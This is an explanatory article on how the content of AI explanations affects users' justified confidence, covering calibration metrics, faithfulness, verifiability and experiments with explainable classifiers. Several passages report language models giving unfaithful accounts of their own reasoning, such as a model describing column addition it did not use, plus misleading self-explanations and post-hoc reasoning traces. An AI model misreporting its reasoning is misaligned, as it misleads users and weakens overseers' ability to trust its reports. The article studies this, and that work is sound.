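# How explanation content affects users' justified confidence in AI outputs

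## What justified confidence is and what an explanation can contain

AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language usually give reasons with their answers, and people use those reasons to decide how much to believe the answers. The reasons can make a user's confidence better justified or merely increase it. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers have tried to work out when each happens, and much depends on what the explanation contains.

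In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, an older language model from OpenAI, a physics question. A moving 1.5 kg cart hits a 0.5 kg cart at rest and sticks to it. What do the two carts have in common straight afterwards? The model correctly picked "velocity" from four options. A chatbot can back such an answer in three ways. It can give reasons why the answer is right, in this case that carts that stick together have to move together, and that because their masses differ, their momentum and kinetic energy must differ too. It can describe how it reached the answer, which may have been only through the question's resemblance to many textbook exercises. Or it can state how sure it is.

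These are different sorts of evidence. A reader who knows some physics can check the reasons. The description of how the system reached its answer is informative only if it is true, which the reader cannot check. A statement of certainty helps only if the system tends to be right more often when it sounds more certain, and nothing guarantees that. Steyvers and colleagues got GPT-3.5 to call itself sure, somewhat sure or not sure of this same correct answer by instructing it to in the prompt. When told to be unsure, the model added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together.

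A *supporting explanation* gives reasons to think the system's answer is correct, whether or not those reasons led the system to it. An *account of the system's reasons* describes what did lead the system to its answer. The same text can do one of these well and the other poorly.

### Confidence, trust and reliance

A user's confidence in an output is how likely they think it is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues measure it by asking people for a probability. They distinguish it from the model's own confidence, which is the probability the model assigns internally to its chosen answer and which users do not normally see. *Justified confidence* is confidence that matches the strength of the user's evidence that the answer is right. It does not depend on whether the answer turns out to be right. A user with good grounds for 70% confidence is justified even if the answer is wrong, but smooth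 prose does not justify certainty.

Trust is broader than confidence, since people usually trust a system and not a single answer. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions are still used in later work on AI, treats trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. *Reliance* is behaviour, which here means adopting the system's answer or acting on it. Trust does not always lead to reliance, because an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

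*Overreliance* means adopting a wrong answer, and *underreliance* means rejecting a right one. Both problems predate chatbots. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and paper mills where operators refused to use automated controllers that might have helped them. They recommend calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do. Trust should also have good resolution, meaning that it changes with how well the system does different things. If a person's trust barely changes between what the system does very well and what it does badly, it has poor resolution even if its average level is about right.

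Trust can match a system's ability for a bad reason, so *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines *warranted trust* by its cause. On this account, a system is trustworthy if it can keep a specific contract, such as giving correct answers. Trust is warranted if that trustworthiness causes it, and the test is whether the trust would change if someone changed the system's real ability.

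Their example is a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build both good interfaces and good models, so the two are correlated. But a user whose trust comes from the interface would go on trusting it if the company kept the interface and swapped in a worse model. That trust is unwarranted even before the swap, while the model is still good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise holds that trust can be appropriate, in that it fits the system, without being warranted.

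The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, make the model worse or better, and then measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. In explanations, fluent writing is the equivalent of the polished interface. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that language models' false statements often match their true ones in tone and fluency, so confidence based only on fluency would persist even if the answer changed from right to wrong.

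### Calibration and discrimination

Because researchers can't inspect a user's evidence directly, they can instead collect many AI answers, ask users how confident they are in each, and compare that confidence with whether the answers are right. *Calibration* is how closely a user's confidence matches how often the answers are right. *Discrimination* is how well the user's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

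Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers and gets six right. A user who says they are 60% confident in every answer is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which four are wrong. A second user, who says 90% every time, is 30 points too confident and can't tell either. A third says 95% for the right answers and 5% for the wrong ones, and so is well calibrated and also good at telling them apart, which is called discrimination. A fourth says 90% for the right answers and 70% for the wrong ones. This user discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because they still think each wrong answer is probably right.

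| The user's confidence | Expected calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for all ten answers | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% for all ten answers | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 95% for the six right, 5% for the four wrong | 0.05 | 1 |
| 90% for the six right, 70% for the four wrong | 0.34 | 1 |

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into *M* bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

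$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

*N* is the number of answers and |*B*ₘ| is the number in bin *m*. The user who says 95% and 5% has six answers in a bin with confidence 0.95 and accuracy 1, and four in a bin with confidence 0.05 and accuracy 0. Both gaps are 0.05, so the error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. For the user who says 90% and 70%, the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.34.

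For discrimination researchers use the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{right}}\,N_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{\text{right}}}\sum_{j=1}^{N_{\text{wrong}}}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}(C_i > C_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(C_i = C_j)\Bigr]$$

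*C*ᵢ is the user's confidence in the *i*th right answer and *C*ⱼ the confidence in the *j*th wrong one; the symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The user who never varies ties on all 24 and scores 0.5, which is chance. (Steyvers and colleagues print the formula without the term for ties, which would give that user 0.)

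The calibration error ignores direction, so it is the same for a user whose confidence is 30 points too low as for one whose confidence is 30 points too high. It also needs a lot of data. Each participant in the Steyvers experiments saw 40 questions, which was too few to calculate the error for individuals, so the researchers calculated it for whole groups and calculated only the AUC for each person.

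Neither number directly measures justified confidence. If a user knows only that the chatbot gets about six in ten answers right, the evidence supports 60% confidence in each answer. One sentence about the chatbot's track record would fully correct the miscalibration of the user who says 90%, but the AUC would stay at 0.5. To raise the AUC, an explanation has to give the user information that differs between right and wrong answers.

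Studies that report on "trust" may be measuring any of these things. Raees and Papangelis distinguish perceived trust, measured by questionnaires, from demonstrated trust, inferred from behaviour, and from attempts to combine the two. They found the constructs fragmented even among the 22 studies they reviewed, all of which aimed to measure appropriate reliance with objective metrics. Small differences in definition can produce very different results. Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of wrong answers among those a user judged to be right. If a user accepts all ten of the chatbot's answers and four are wrong, their false trust is 40%. A study that measured the share of wrong answers people adopt would put the same user's overreliance at 100%, because they accepted all four.

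### Detail, and the system's own reasons

Explanations vary in how much detail they give. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the shortest kind, a bare statement of certainty, had a median of nine words, while GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115. Length is at best a rough guide to detail, because an added sentence may contain a step that the reader can check or may just repeat the conclusion, as the last line of GPT-3.5's standard explanation of the carts did.

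An explanation's length does not show how well it reports the system's own reasons, since a long explanation may contain none of them and a single line may state the one that determined the answer. The key distinction comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is *plausible* if readers find it convincing and *faithful* if it names what actually determined the system's answer.

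In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set conditions for a faithful explanation. Its steps must affect the answer, so that replacing a step with its opposite would change the answer. The answer must depend on those steps and not on an unmentioned hint in the prompt. The explanation must include every critical cause, though not every internal computation. They also ask for sound reasoning, but concede that faithfulness does not strictly require it, because a model may reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

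One of their cases, taken from work by Lindsey and colleagues on the internals of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, shows that an explanation can support an answer without being faithful to the system's reasons. To add 36 and 59, the model used something like a lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60, alongside other features that did addition. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. This is an excellent supporting explanation, because anyone can follow it and confirm that the answer is 95, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out the lookup.

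So an unfaithful explanation can give a user good grounds for believing an answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment about a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly drove its decision. It actually highlights random meaningful words when the decision is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Neither kind of highlighting reflects how the system made its decision, but users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation. They would therefore accept more right decisions and fewer wrong ones, and do better at their task. Jacovi and Goldberg meant this as a warning to researchers not to infer that an explanation is faithful because it helps people. The example also shows that a test of faithfulness cannot establish whether an explanation helps people judge answers.

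Faithfulness still matters because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer can expose the flaw that produced it, while a plausible but unfaithful one can hide it. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the convincing explanation that comes with it for the model's actual reasoning. Readers cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful, since they would already need to understand the model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes the explanations that language models give of their own answers as "highly plausible, questionably faithful", and suggests that people treat them as arguments to weigh. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies, and researchers can test for it only by indirect methods that do not always agree.

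### Reasoning traces, summaries and post-hoc explanations

Many current language models write a *reasoning trace*, also known as a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. Because this text comes first and looks like working, readers easily take it for an account of the system's reasons. A *post-hoc explanation* is one the system generates after the answer is fixed, typically to argue for it. A *two-sided explanation* gives arguments for and against the system's answer.

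For their experiment, Palod and colleagues used DeepSeek R1 to produce the answers and traces, a second model to condense the traces into summaries, and a third to write the post-hoc explanations. Because the third model had played no part in reaching the answers, its explanations could support the answers but could hardly report the reasons behind them.

A reasoning trace is more likely than an explanation written after the answer to describe how the model reached that answer, but coming first does not prove that it does. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes cases in which the model has in effect settled on its answer before the trace begins.

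Most users of commercial systems never see the trace. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* states that the company does not expose the raw text but offers a summary on request. Google describes its thought summaries as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, a different model from the one that answered writes the summary, and no setting returns the original. The exceptions are mainly models that anyone can download and run, such as DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A summary adds another source of error because it may omit or misdescribe reasons in a trace that may already misdescribe the system's process.

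OpenAI's guide includes a sample in which the question is about the capital of France, the answer is one short sentence, and the summary is about seventy words long. The summary describes the answer as a well-known fact, then mentions a plan to be brief and a passing thought about adding a hint of Parisian charm. It is fairly detailed and has the form of an account of the system's reasons, but almost none of it bears on whether the capital is Paris.

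An explanation can affect only the people who look at it, whatever it contains. *Explanation uptake* is whether users open, read, question and act on the explanations they get. Software design partly determines uptake in advance. By default, Anthropic's newest models return no summary of their reasoning, so an application built on them has none to show its users unless a developer changes the setting.

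## Arguments about when an explanation should change a user's confidence

An explanation is evidence about whether the answer is right. How much it should change a user's confidence depends on how much more likely such an explanation is when the answer is right than when it is wrong.

Suppose a chatbot gets 70 of 100 answers right, and the user knows this. If the user finds its explanations convincing for 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, 56 right answers and 24 wrong ones have convincing explanations. Since 56 is 70% of 80, a convincing explanation should not change the user's confidence. If the user instead finds the explanations convincing for only 40% of the wrong answers, 56 right answers and 12 wrong ones have convincing explanations, so a convincing explanation should raise the user's confidence to about 82%. Only 14 of the other 32 answers are right, so an unconvincing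 explanation should lower the user's confidence to about 44%.

Bayes' rule gives the same results in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{convincing})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{convincing})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. With 80% and 80%, it is 1, and the odds stay at 7 to 3. With 80% and 40%, it is 2, which makes the odds 14 to 3, or 82%. In this second case, the ratio for an unconvincing explanation is 20% to 60%, or one third, which makes the odds 7 to 9.

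Across all hundred answers, the 82% and the 44% still average 70%, because explaining an answer that is already fixed does not make it more likely to be right. If explanations justify more confidence in some answers, they must therefore justify less in others. A user who starts at 70% and comes away more confident in nearly every answer has become overconfident.

Extra detail can make explanations less useful for judging whether an answer is right. Suppose the company lengthens the explanations, and users now find them convincing for 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Users would probably prefer the new version, but a convincing explanation would now justify only 71% confidence in the answer. Detail helps only if users can see a difference between the details given for right and wrong answers.

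*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal as how much it could reduce a person's expected losses if they used it as well as possible. Suppose a user only has to judge whether each of 100 answers is right, and 70 are. Without explanations, the best policy is to accept every answer, which gives 70 correct judgements. With the explanations that convince users of 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, accepting the convincing cases and rejecting the others gives 56 + 18 = 74. The longer explanations add nothing by this measure, because an answer with an unconvincing one is still 54% likely to be right, so the best policy is still to accept everything. Real users may do worse than these figures, since people give signals too much or too little weight.

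In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants made a decision alone, then saw an AI prediction, then saw an explanation. Their average confidence rating rose from 3.61 after the prediction to 3.81 after the explanation, but their accuracy did not improve. The explanation's effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong predictions. This suggests a likelihood ratio near 1, though a small difference may have gone undetected.

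Readers also can't use a difference between explanations if they overlook it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in models' written reasoning and asked people to rate their trust from 1 to 7. Trust averaged 1.99 among people who spotted the error and 3.12 among those who missed it, close to the 3.23 for reasoning with no planted error. Some of the gap between the two groups may come from distrustful people looking harder for mistakes, but the people who missed the error got no warning from it.

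Developers have a reason to push the ratio towards 1, because users like convincing explanations whether or not the answers are right. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), also by Jacovi and Goldberg, describes this as a mismatch of incentives between the model and its user, and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

### Explanations that let the user check the answer

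An explanation most reliably achieves a high likelihood ratio by letting the user check the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they make such checking possible. Its main example is a system that judges whether a maze has a route from entrance to exit. If the system answers only "yes", the user must either solve the maze or trust the system. If it also draws the route, the user can check the answer by following it. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick.

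No system can draw an unbroken route through a maze that has none, so a careful reader will never find an explanation for a wrong "yes" convincing. The likelihood ratio for a convincing explanation is therefore infinite. A drawn route that passes through a wall does not support a "yes", but another route may exist, so the user should become less confident without concluding that the answer is "no".

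Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments to support their case. In the five where they judged that the explanation let users verify the AI's output, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did just as well without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the published results themselves, so it is consistent with their theory but doesn't independently test it. Even when an explanation allows verification, users must also find checking worth the effort.

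Many questions can't be fully checked when they are asked, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications that receive identical advice from a system, but one borrower defaults and the other repays. No explanation based on the applications could have shown which borrower would default. In such cases a user can have at most a well-founded probability, and an explanation that raises their confidence from 70% to 95% has almost certainly misled them.

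Other explanations let users check something that doesn't establish whether the output is correct. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a system wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that led to the label, such as praise for the special effects. The phrases are all in the review, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible, and a reader who looks only at the highlights will miss that. Highlighting works well when a user asks where Einstein was born and the system highlights "Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, because that word is enough to verify the answer.

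Fok and Weld accept that verification comes in degrees. They expect that showing 90% of a route through a maze would still help, because it leaves the user little to do. For a maze with three exits, where the user wants to know which is nearest, they predict that showing a route to the recommended exit would not help, but showing the shortest routes to all three would. Even then, the user would have to trust that each route was the shortest to its exit or spend time looking for shortcuts.

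If partial checks count, the theory comes close to the likelihood-ratio calculation, and verification is only one way to get a ratio above 1. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) make this objection directly in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They start from the mathematical result that an explanation computed only from the input and the system's own prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. Such a reasoner would not need the chatbot to explain why colliding carts that stick together share a velocity. Explanations help people because people don't get everything they could out of the information they have.

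On this view, an explanation can be useful without showing that the answer is right. It might lead a doctor to re-examine part of an X-ray she had skimmed, or show her that the system does badly on cases like this one, so that she relies more on what she knows about the patient. In a demonstration with hospital records and chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues found that none of four standard kinds of explanation carried much information of its own beyond what was already in simulated human decisions, so any large benefit would have had to come from people reading the X-rays and records better.

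They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which highlighting words raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Fok and Weld count this experiment as a failure because their standard is whether people and AI together do better than either does alone. By the weaker standard of whether people improved, the explanations helped even though they didn't let people verify the AI's answers. However, highlighting words at random raised accuracy by about 7 points, and the margins of error overlap, so much of the benefit may not have come from the content of the explanations.

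Verifying an answer is therefore sufficient to justify a change in a user's confidence, but not necessary. The objection does not refute Fok and Weld's warning that, in ordinary practice, explanations often give users nothing to check and no other way to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### What the system's own reasons add

Fok and Weld think an explanation's faithfulness matters little for a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards, and the justification is useful if it lets someone else check the answer. Conversely, a list of the thousands of numerical weights in a large model may be perfectly faithful but useless to a person deciding whether to believe one prediction.

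A hypothetical hospital trains a classifier to find lung cancer. The scanner in its cancer ward leaves a small mark in the corner of every image, and nine in ten of the marked scans show cancer, so the classifier learns to look for the mark. A second hospital then buys the classifier, but it uses the same type of scanner for all its patients, and only one in ten of them has cancer.

The classifier correctly reports cancer in a patient at the second hospital. If a faithful explanation points to the mark, the doctor should return to her initial 10%, even though the diagnosis is right, because the classifier's output indicates only which machine took the scan. If an unfaithful explanation instead describes an irregular patch of dense tissue, her confidence will probably rise, though nothing the classifier did justifies the increase. If she looks at the scan and sees such a patch herself, she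 has good evidence, but it comes from her own reading of the scan.

At the first hospital, the mark is associated with cancer. A doctor there who learns about it might reasonably stay at 90%, but she already knew that the patient came from the cancer ward, so the classifier has added nothing. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* argues more generally that assistance depends on how valuable the AI's signal is when combined with what the person already knows.

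*Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined three types of lung-cancer classifier with LIME, a method that estimates which parts of an image drove a prediction. Wrong predictions tended to rely on areas outside the lung tissue, and correct ones on areas inside it. If this holds elsewhere, showing doctors which areas drove a prediction would help them tell right predictions from wrong ones, although LIME's estimates are approximate.

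A faithful explanation can cite bad reasons and an unfaithful one good reasons, so there are four cases:

| | Good reasons | Bad reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | More confidence in this answer and in similar ones | Less confidence in this answer and in similar ones, even if this one is right |
| **Unfaithful** | More confidence in this answer if the user can check the reasons, but not in similar ones | No support from the argument, and no information about what produced the answer |

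The model that added 36 and 59 said it carried the one, which is a sound way to get the answer but not the method it used. Its user can be sure that 95 is correct but has learned nothing about how the model will handle longer sums. When an explanation is unfaithful and its reasons are also bad, the user should base their confidence on the system's track record, or be somewhat less confident than that if bad arguments accompany wrong answers more often than right ones.

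An answer can be right even if the explanation faithfully reports a bad reason for it. Fok and Weld point out that a user who sees a bad reason may reject a right answer, and that even a user who avoids this mistake has to solve the problem from scratch. A reason can also seem strange without being bad. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats a faithful but implausible explanation as evidence of a problem with the model, such as fitting to noise in its training data. But *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that a model can work in ways very different from human knowledge. Some of those ways could be sound, so a doctor who doesn't recognize a pattern should want to know whether it holds for new patients before she dismisses it.

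Users also cannot treat a faithful explanation as a sign that the answer is right. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of clinical language models, found that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than explanations of incorrect ones. It compares such models to a medical student who has memorised that confused elderly patients usually have delirium. The student does well in exams but misses the patient whose heart trace pointed to something else.

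All this assumes that users know whether an explanation is faithful, but they usually don't. Mayne and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that about 7% of self-explanations from leading models and 15% from small ones are highly misleading. Users who can't tell which explanations are misleading can judge only whether the reasons look good.

### Knowing how the system got its answer

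An account of the system's reasons can be useful even when it contains no argument for the answer. Suppose our chatbot looked up 50 of its 100 answers and got 45 of them right, and recalled the other 50 from training and got 25 right. The user's confidence should fall from 70% to 50% if the chatbot truthfully reports "I recalled this and did not look it up", and rise to 90% if it truthfully reports looking the answer up. The result from Guo and colleagues does not rule this out, because even an ideal reasoner could not always work out from a question and its answer whether the chatbot had looked the answer up. But if the chatbot claims to have looked up every answer, the user's confidence should stay at 70%.

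The philosophical theory of reliabilism explains why a process can matter this much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly yields true beliefs. He imagined a man who has good grounds for a conclusion but believes it out of wishful thinking. The grounds do not justify his belief because they did not produce it.

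A chatbot that gives good reasons it did not use resembles Arthur, but its user does not necessarily. If the user works through the reasons and believes the answer because of them, the belief is based on good reasoning, whatever went on inside the chatbot. The comparison with Arthur does count against the confidence of a user who merely sees that there are reasons and takes this as a sign that the chatbot reasoned well.

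Reliabilists have applied their theory to computers. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2019) argued that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation reliably gives trustworthy results. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extended this argument to algorithms in general, including machine learning. On this view, a user does not need to see inside a system to be justified in believing its outputs.

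The best-known objection is a thought experiment by the philosopher Laurence BonJour. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his own powers. One day he finds himself believing that the president is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief is unjustified even though Norman is reliable, and most people who hear the story are inclined to agree. A user who believes a reliable chatbot without evidence of its reliability is much like Norman. To be justified in their confidence, the user needs such evidence, which could be a record of past accuracy or a true report of how the chatbot got this answer. One reply to BonJour is that people judge beliefs using mental lists of processes they consider reliable or unreliable. Most people's lists already include the processes described by "I looked it up" and "I guessed."

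Philosophers who study testimony disagree about how much of this evidence a listener needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes local reductionists, who require positive reasons to think that the speaker is reliable on this particular occasion. Their opponents hold that people may believe what they hear unless they have reason to doubt it. Both can use a report that the chatbot relied on memory. A local reductionist can use it to judge whether there is positive reason to believe the answer, and an opponent might treat it as a reason for doubt, for instance when the question is about yesterday's share price.

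Some go further and hold that a listener inherits the speaker's own evidence. The system's real reasons would then be decisive, because a user who believed the scan classifier would be relying on the mark whatever explanation they were given. But suppose two detectives each tell you that exactly one person robbed a restaurant, and you don't know that they have evidence against different people. You seem justified in believing that there was one thief, yet their combined evidence doesn't support it. In another well-known case, a creationist teacher accurately teaches evolution from the textbook. Her pupils can learn from her even though she doesn't believe what she teaches, so a chatbot need not have beliefs of its own for people to learn from it.

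*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects the comparison with testimony because, it argues, a language model cannot deserve trust: it has no internal means of testing or withdrawing a claim. This is a good reason not to treat a chatbot's "I'm sure" like a colleague's, but it does less to weaken the case for knowing how an output was produced. Knowing that someone left a thermometer in the sun helps us interpret its reading, even though a thermometer cannot deserve trust in that sense either.

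### Whether a checkable argument needs a source

Against all this, a user who can check an argument may reply that they need not care where it came from. A proof is as good from a fool as from a professor. In terms of probability, once the user has fully taken in the argument, learning its source should not change their confidence:

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{argument},\text{source})=P(\text{right}\mid\text{argument})$$

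Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* seems to support the opposite view. A hired arguer has to persuade people that a diamond is in box B, so he writes down that conclusion first and then looks for arguments to support it. Yudkowsky argues that the conclusion's connection with the truth was fixed when the arguer wrote it down, and nothing he adds later can improve it. Post-hoc explanations likewise don't improve the chatbot's accuracy, which stays at 70 right answers in 100.

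But the reader may still learn something from the arguments. If good arguments are harder to find for false conclusions, even a hired arguer will convince readers more often when he is right, and the 80% and 40% in the first calculation depend only on that difference. The reader should not, however, treat the arguer's case as an impartial survey of the evidence.

The equation fully holds only when the argument is a proof and the reader can follow each step. If the steps about the colliding carts are valid, no further fact can invalidate them. Most arguments are weaker than proofs. A case for a diagnosis may contain only true statements and still leave out the test result that counts against the diagnosis, just as the highlights left out the end of the film review. So it matters whether the system weighed the evidence on both sides or only gathered support for an answer it already had.

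How much an explanation should change a user's confidence also depends on what the user knows. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that technical vocabulary may convince a patient, while a doctor sees that the reasoning is flawed or the content invented. They also hold that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", which is too strong if the user can check the argument, but about right otherwise.

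Many people can check only part of an explanation on their own. For example, a parent asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a child who weighs 18 kg, and it answers 180 mg because the dose is 10 mg per kilogram. The parent can check the multiplication without knowing how the chatbot did it. But if the chatbot recalled the 10 mg figure instead of looking it up, the parent should read the leaflet before giving the dose.

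## Experiments with prediction tools that explain themselves

Before chatbots became common, most research on AI explanations concerned classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as good and bad credit risks. In a typical experiment, a classifier advised participants on a series of cases, and some participants also saw an explanation of each piece of advice. The explanation might highlight the words that most influenced the classification, show how much each feature of the case contributed, or present similar cases from the training data. Researchers hoped that people would notice when an explanation made no sense and reject the advice.

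Most of these experiments measured reliance, not confidence, but *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) measured self-reported confidence. People who got AI advice were slightly more confident on average than people who worked alone, but adding explanations did not raise their confidence further. So explanations do not always inflate confidence. Whether they help people separate good advice from bad was a harder question.

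### Confidence scores and highlighted words

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) compared explanations with a simpler aid, the AI's confidence score. They gave people eight facts about someone in the 1994 census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and asked whether that person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Participants practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more. Each time, they made a guess, saw some information from the AI, and chose between their guess and the AI's. They gained 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 for a wrong one. On their own they were right 65% of the time, and the AI was right 75% of the time.

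In the first experiment, with 72 people, half saw how many times out of ten the AI was right on similar cases. These figures closely matched its actual accuracy. When the AI's confidence was above 80%, people who saw the figure adopted the AI's guess more often than people who did not. At lower confidence, the figure made little difference. People who saw no figure switched to the AI's guess about equally often whether its confidence was very high or close to chance.

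The scores therefore helped participants match their reliance on the AI to its reliability, but their final answers got no more accurate. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so participants who rightly distrusted the AI had no better answer of their own.

A second experiment replaced the score with a bar chart of how much each fact had pushed the prediction up or down. Zhang and colleagues hoped people would be warier when no bar stood out, but participants again switched about equally often at every level of AI confidence. Only nine people saw the charts, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, participants could have added up the bars to see how close the prediction was, and apparently few did.

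By 2020, several experiments had reported that explanations made people more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out a flaw in that evidence. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were 51% accurate, the AI alone was 87% accurate, and people with the AI's help were about 75% accurate. When an AI is that much better than its users, anything that makes them accept its advice more often will raise their accuracy, even an explanation with no useful content.

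Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. The 1,626 participants either judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, with an AI that was 84% accurate, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, with an AI that was 65% accurate. In the review tasks, participants earned extra for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying the AI. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's advice and confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

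On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's advice and the score, and 88% when they also saw highlights explaining the recommended answer. No explanation significantly improved accuracy over the advice and score alone on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects cancelled out on average.

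The way the researchers produced the explanations for the logic questions partly explains this. For right answers, they condensed the explanations in a test preparation book. The book had no arguments for the wrong options, so they wrote some in the same tone and just as concise. Each explanation only supported the answer given, and those for wrong answers were as polished as those for right ones. A reader who couldn't find the flaw in a wrong argument therefore had little else to help them judge the answer.

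For book reviews, by contrast, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation did 5% better than people who saw only the score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to a human reader. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, so they may have become warier of the AI after seeing it get easy reviews wrong.

The researchers also tried an explanation that highlighted evidence for both answers when the AI was less confident. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they did not become significantly more accurate, perhaps because people can doubt the AI without knowing the right answer.

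Another comparison helps show whether an explanation needs to give the system's own reasons. Participants did about equally well whether the highlights they saw came from LIME, which estimates what drove a prediction, or from one of the researchers, who picked a convincing phrase for each side. The hand-picked phrases had nothing to do with how the model worked, but participants liked them. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw these phrases called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the score.

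### Making people think first

These results may occur because people rarely examine each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this by changing when people saw an explanation while keeping its content the same. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate saving and flavour match for each. In a quarter of the cases, it missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. An attentive user could have caught this error because the ingredient was visible in the photograph but missing from the list.

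Some participants saw the suggestion and the explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them. The researchers call these requirements *cognitive forcing functions*. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw everything at once picked the right ingredient to remove 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those who faced a forcing function. Overreliance was 64% without a forcing function and 48% with one.

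That is a large improvement, but people with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so even participants who had to pause did much worse on them than they would have without the AI's advice. Across all the questions, the advice helped on average because it was usually right.

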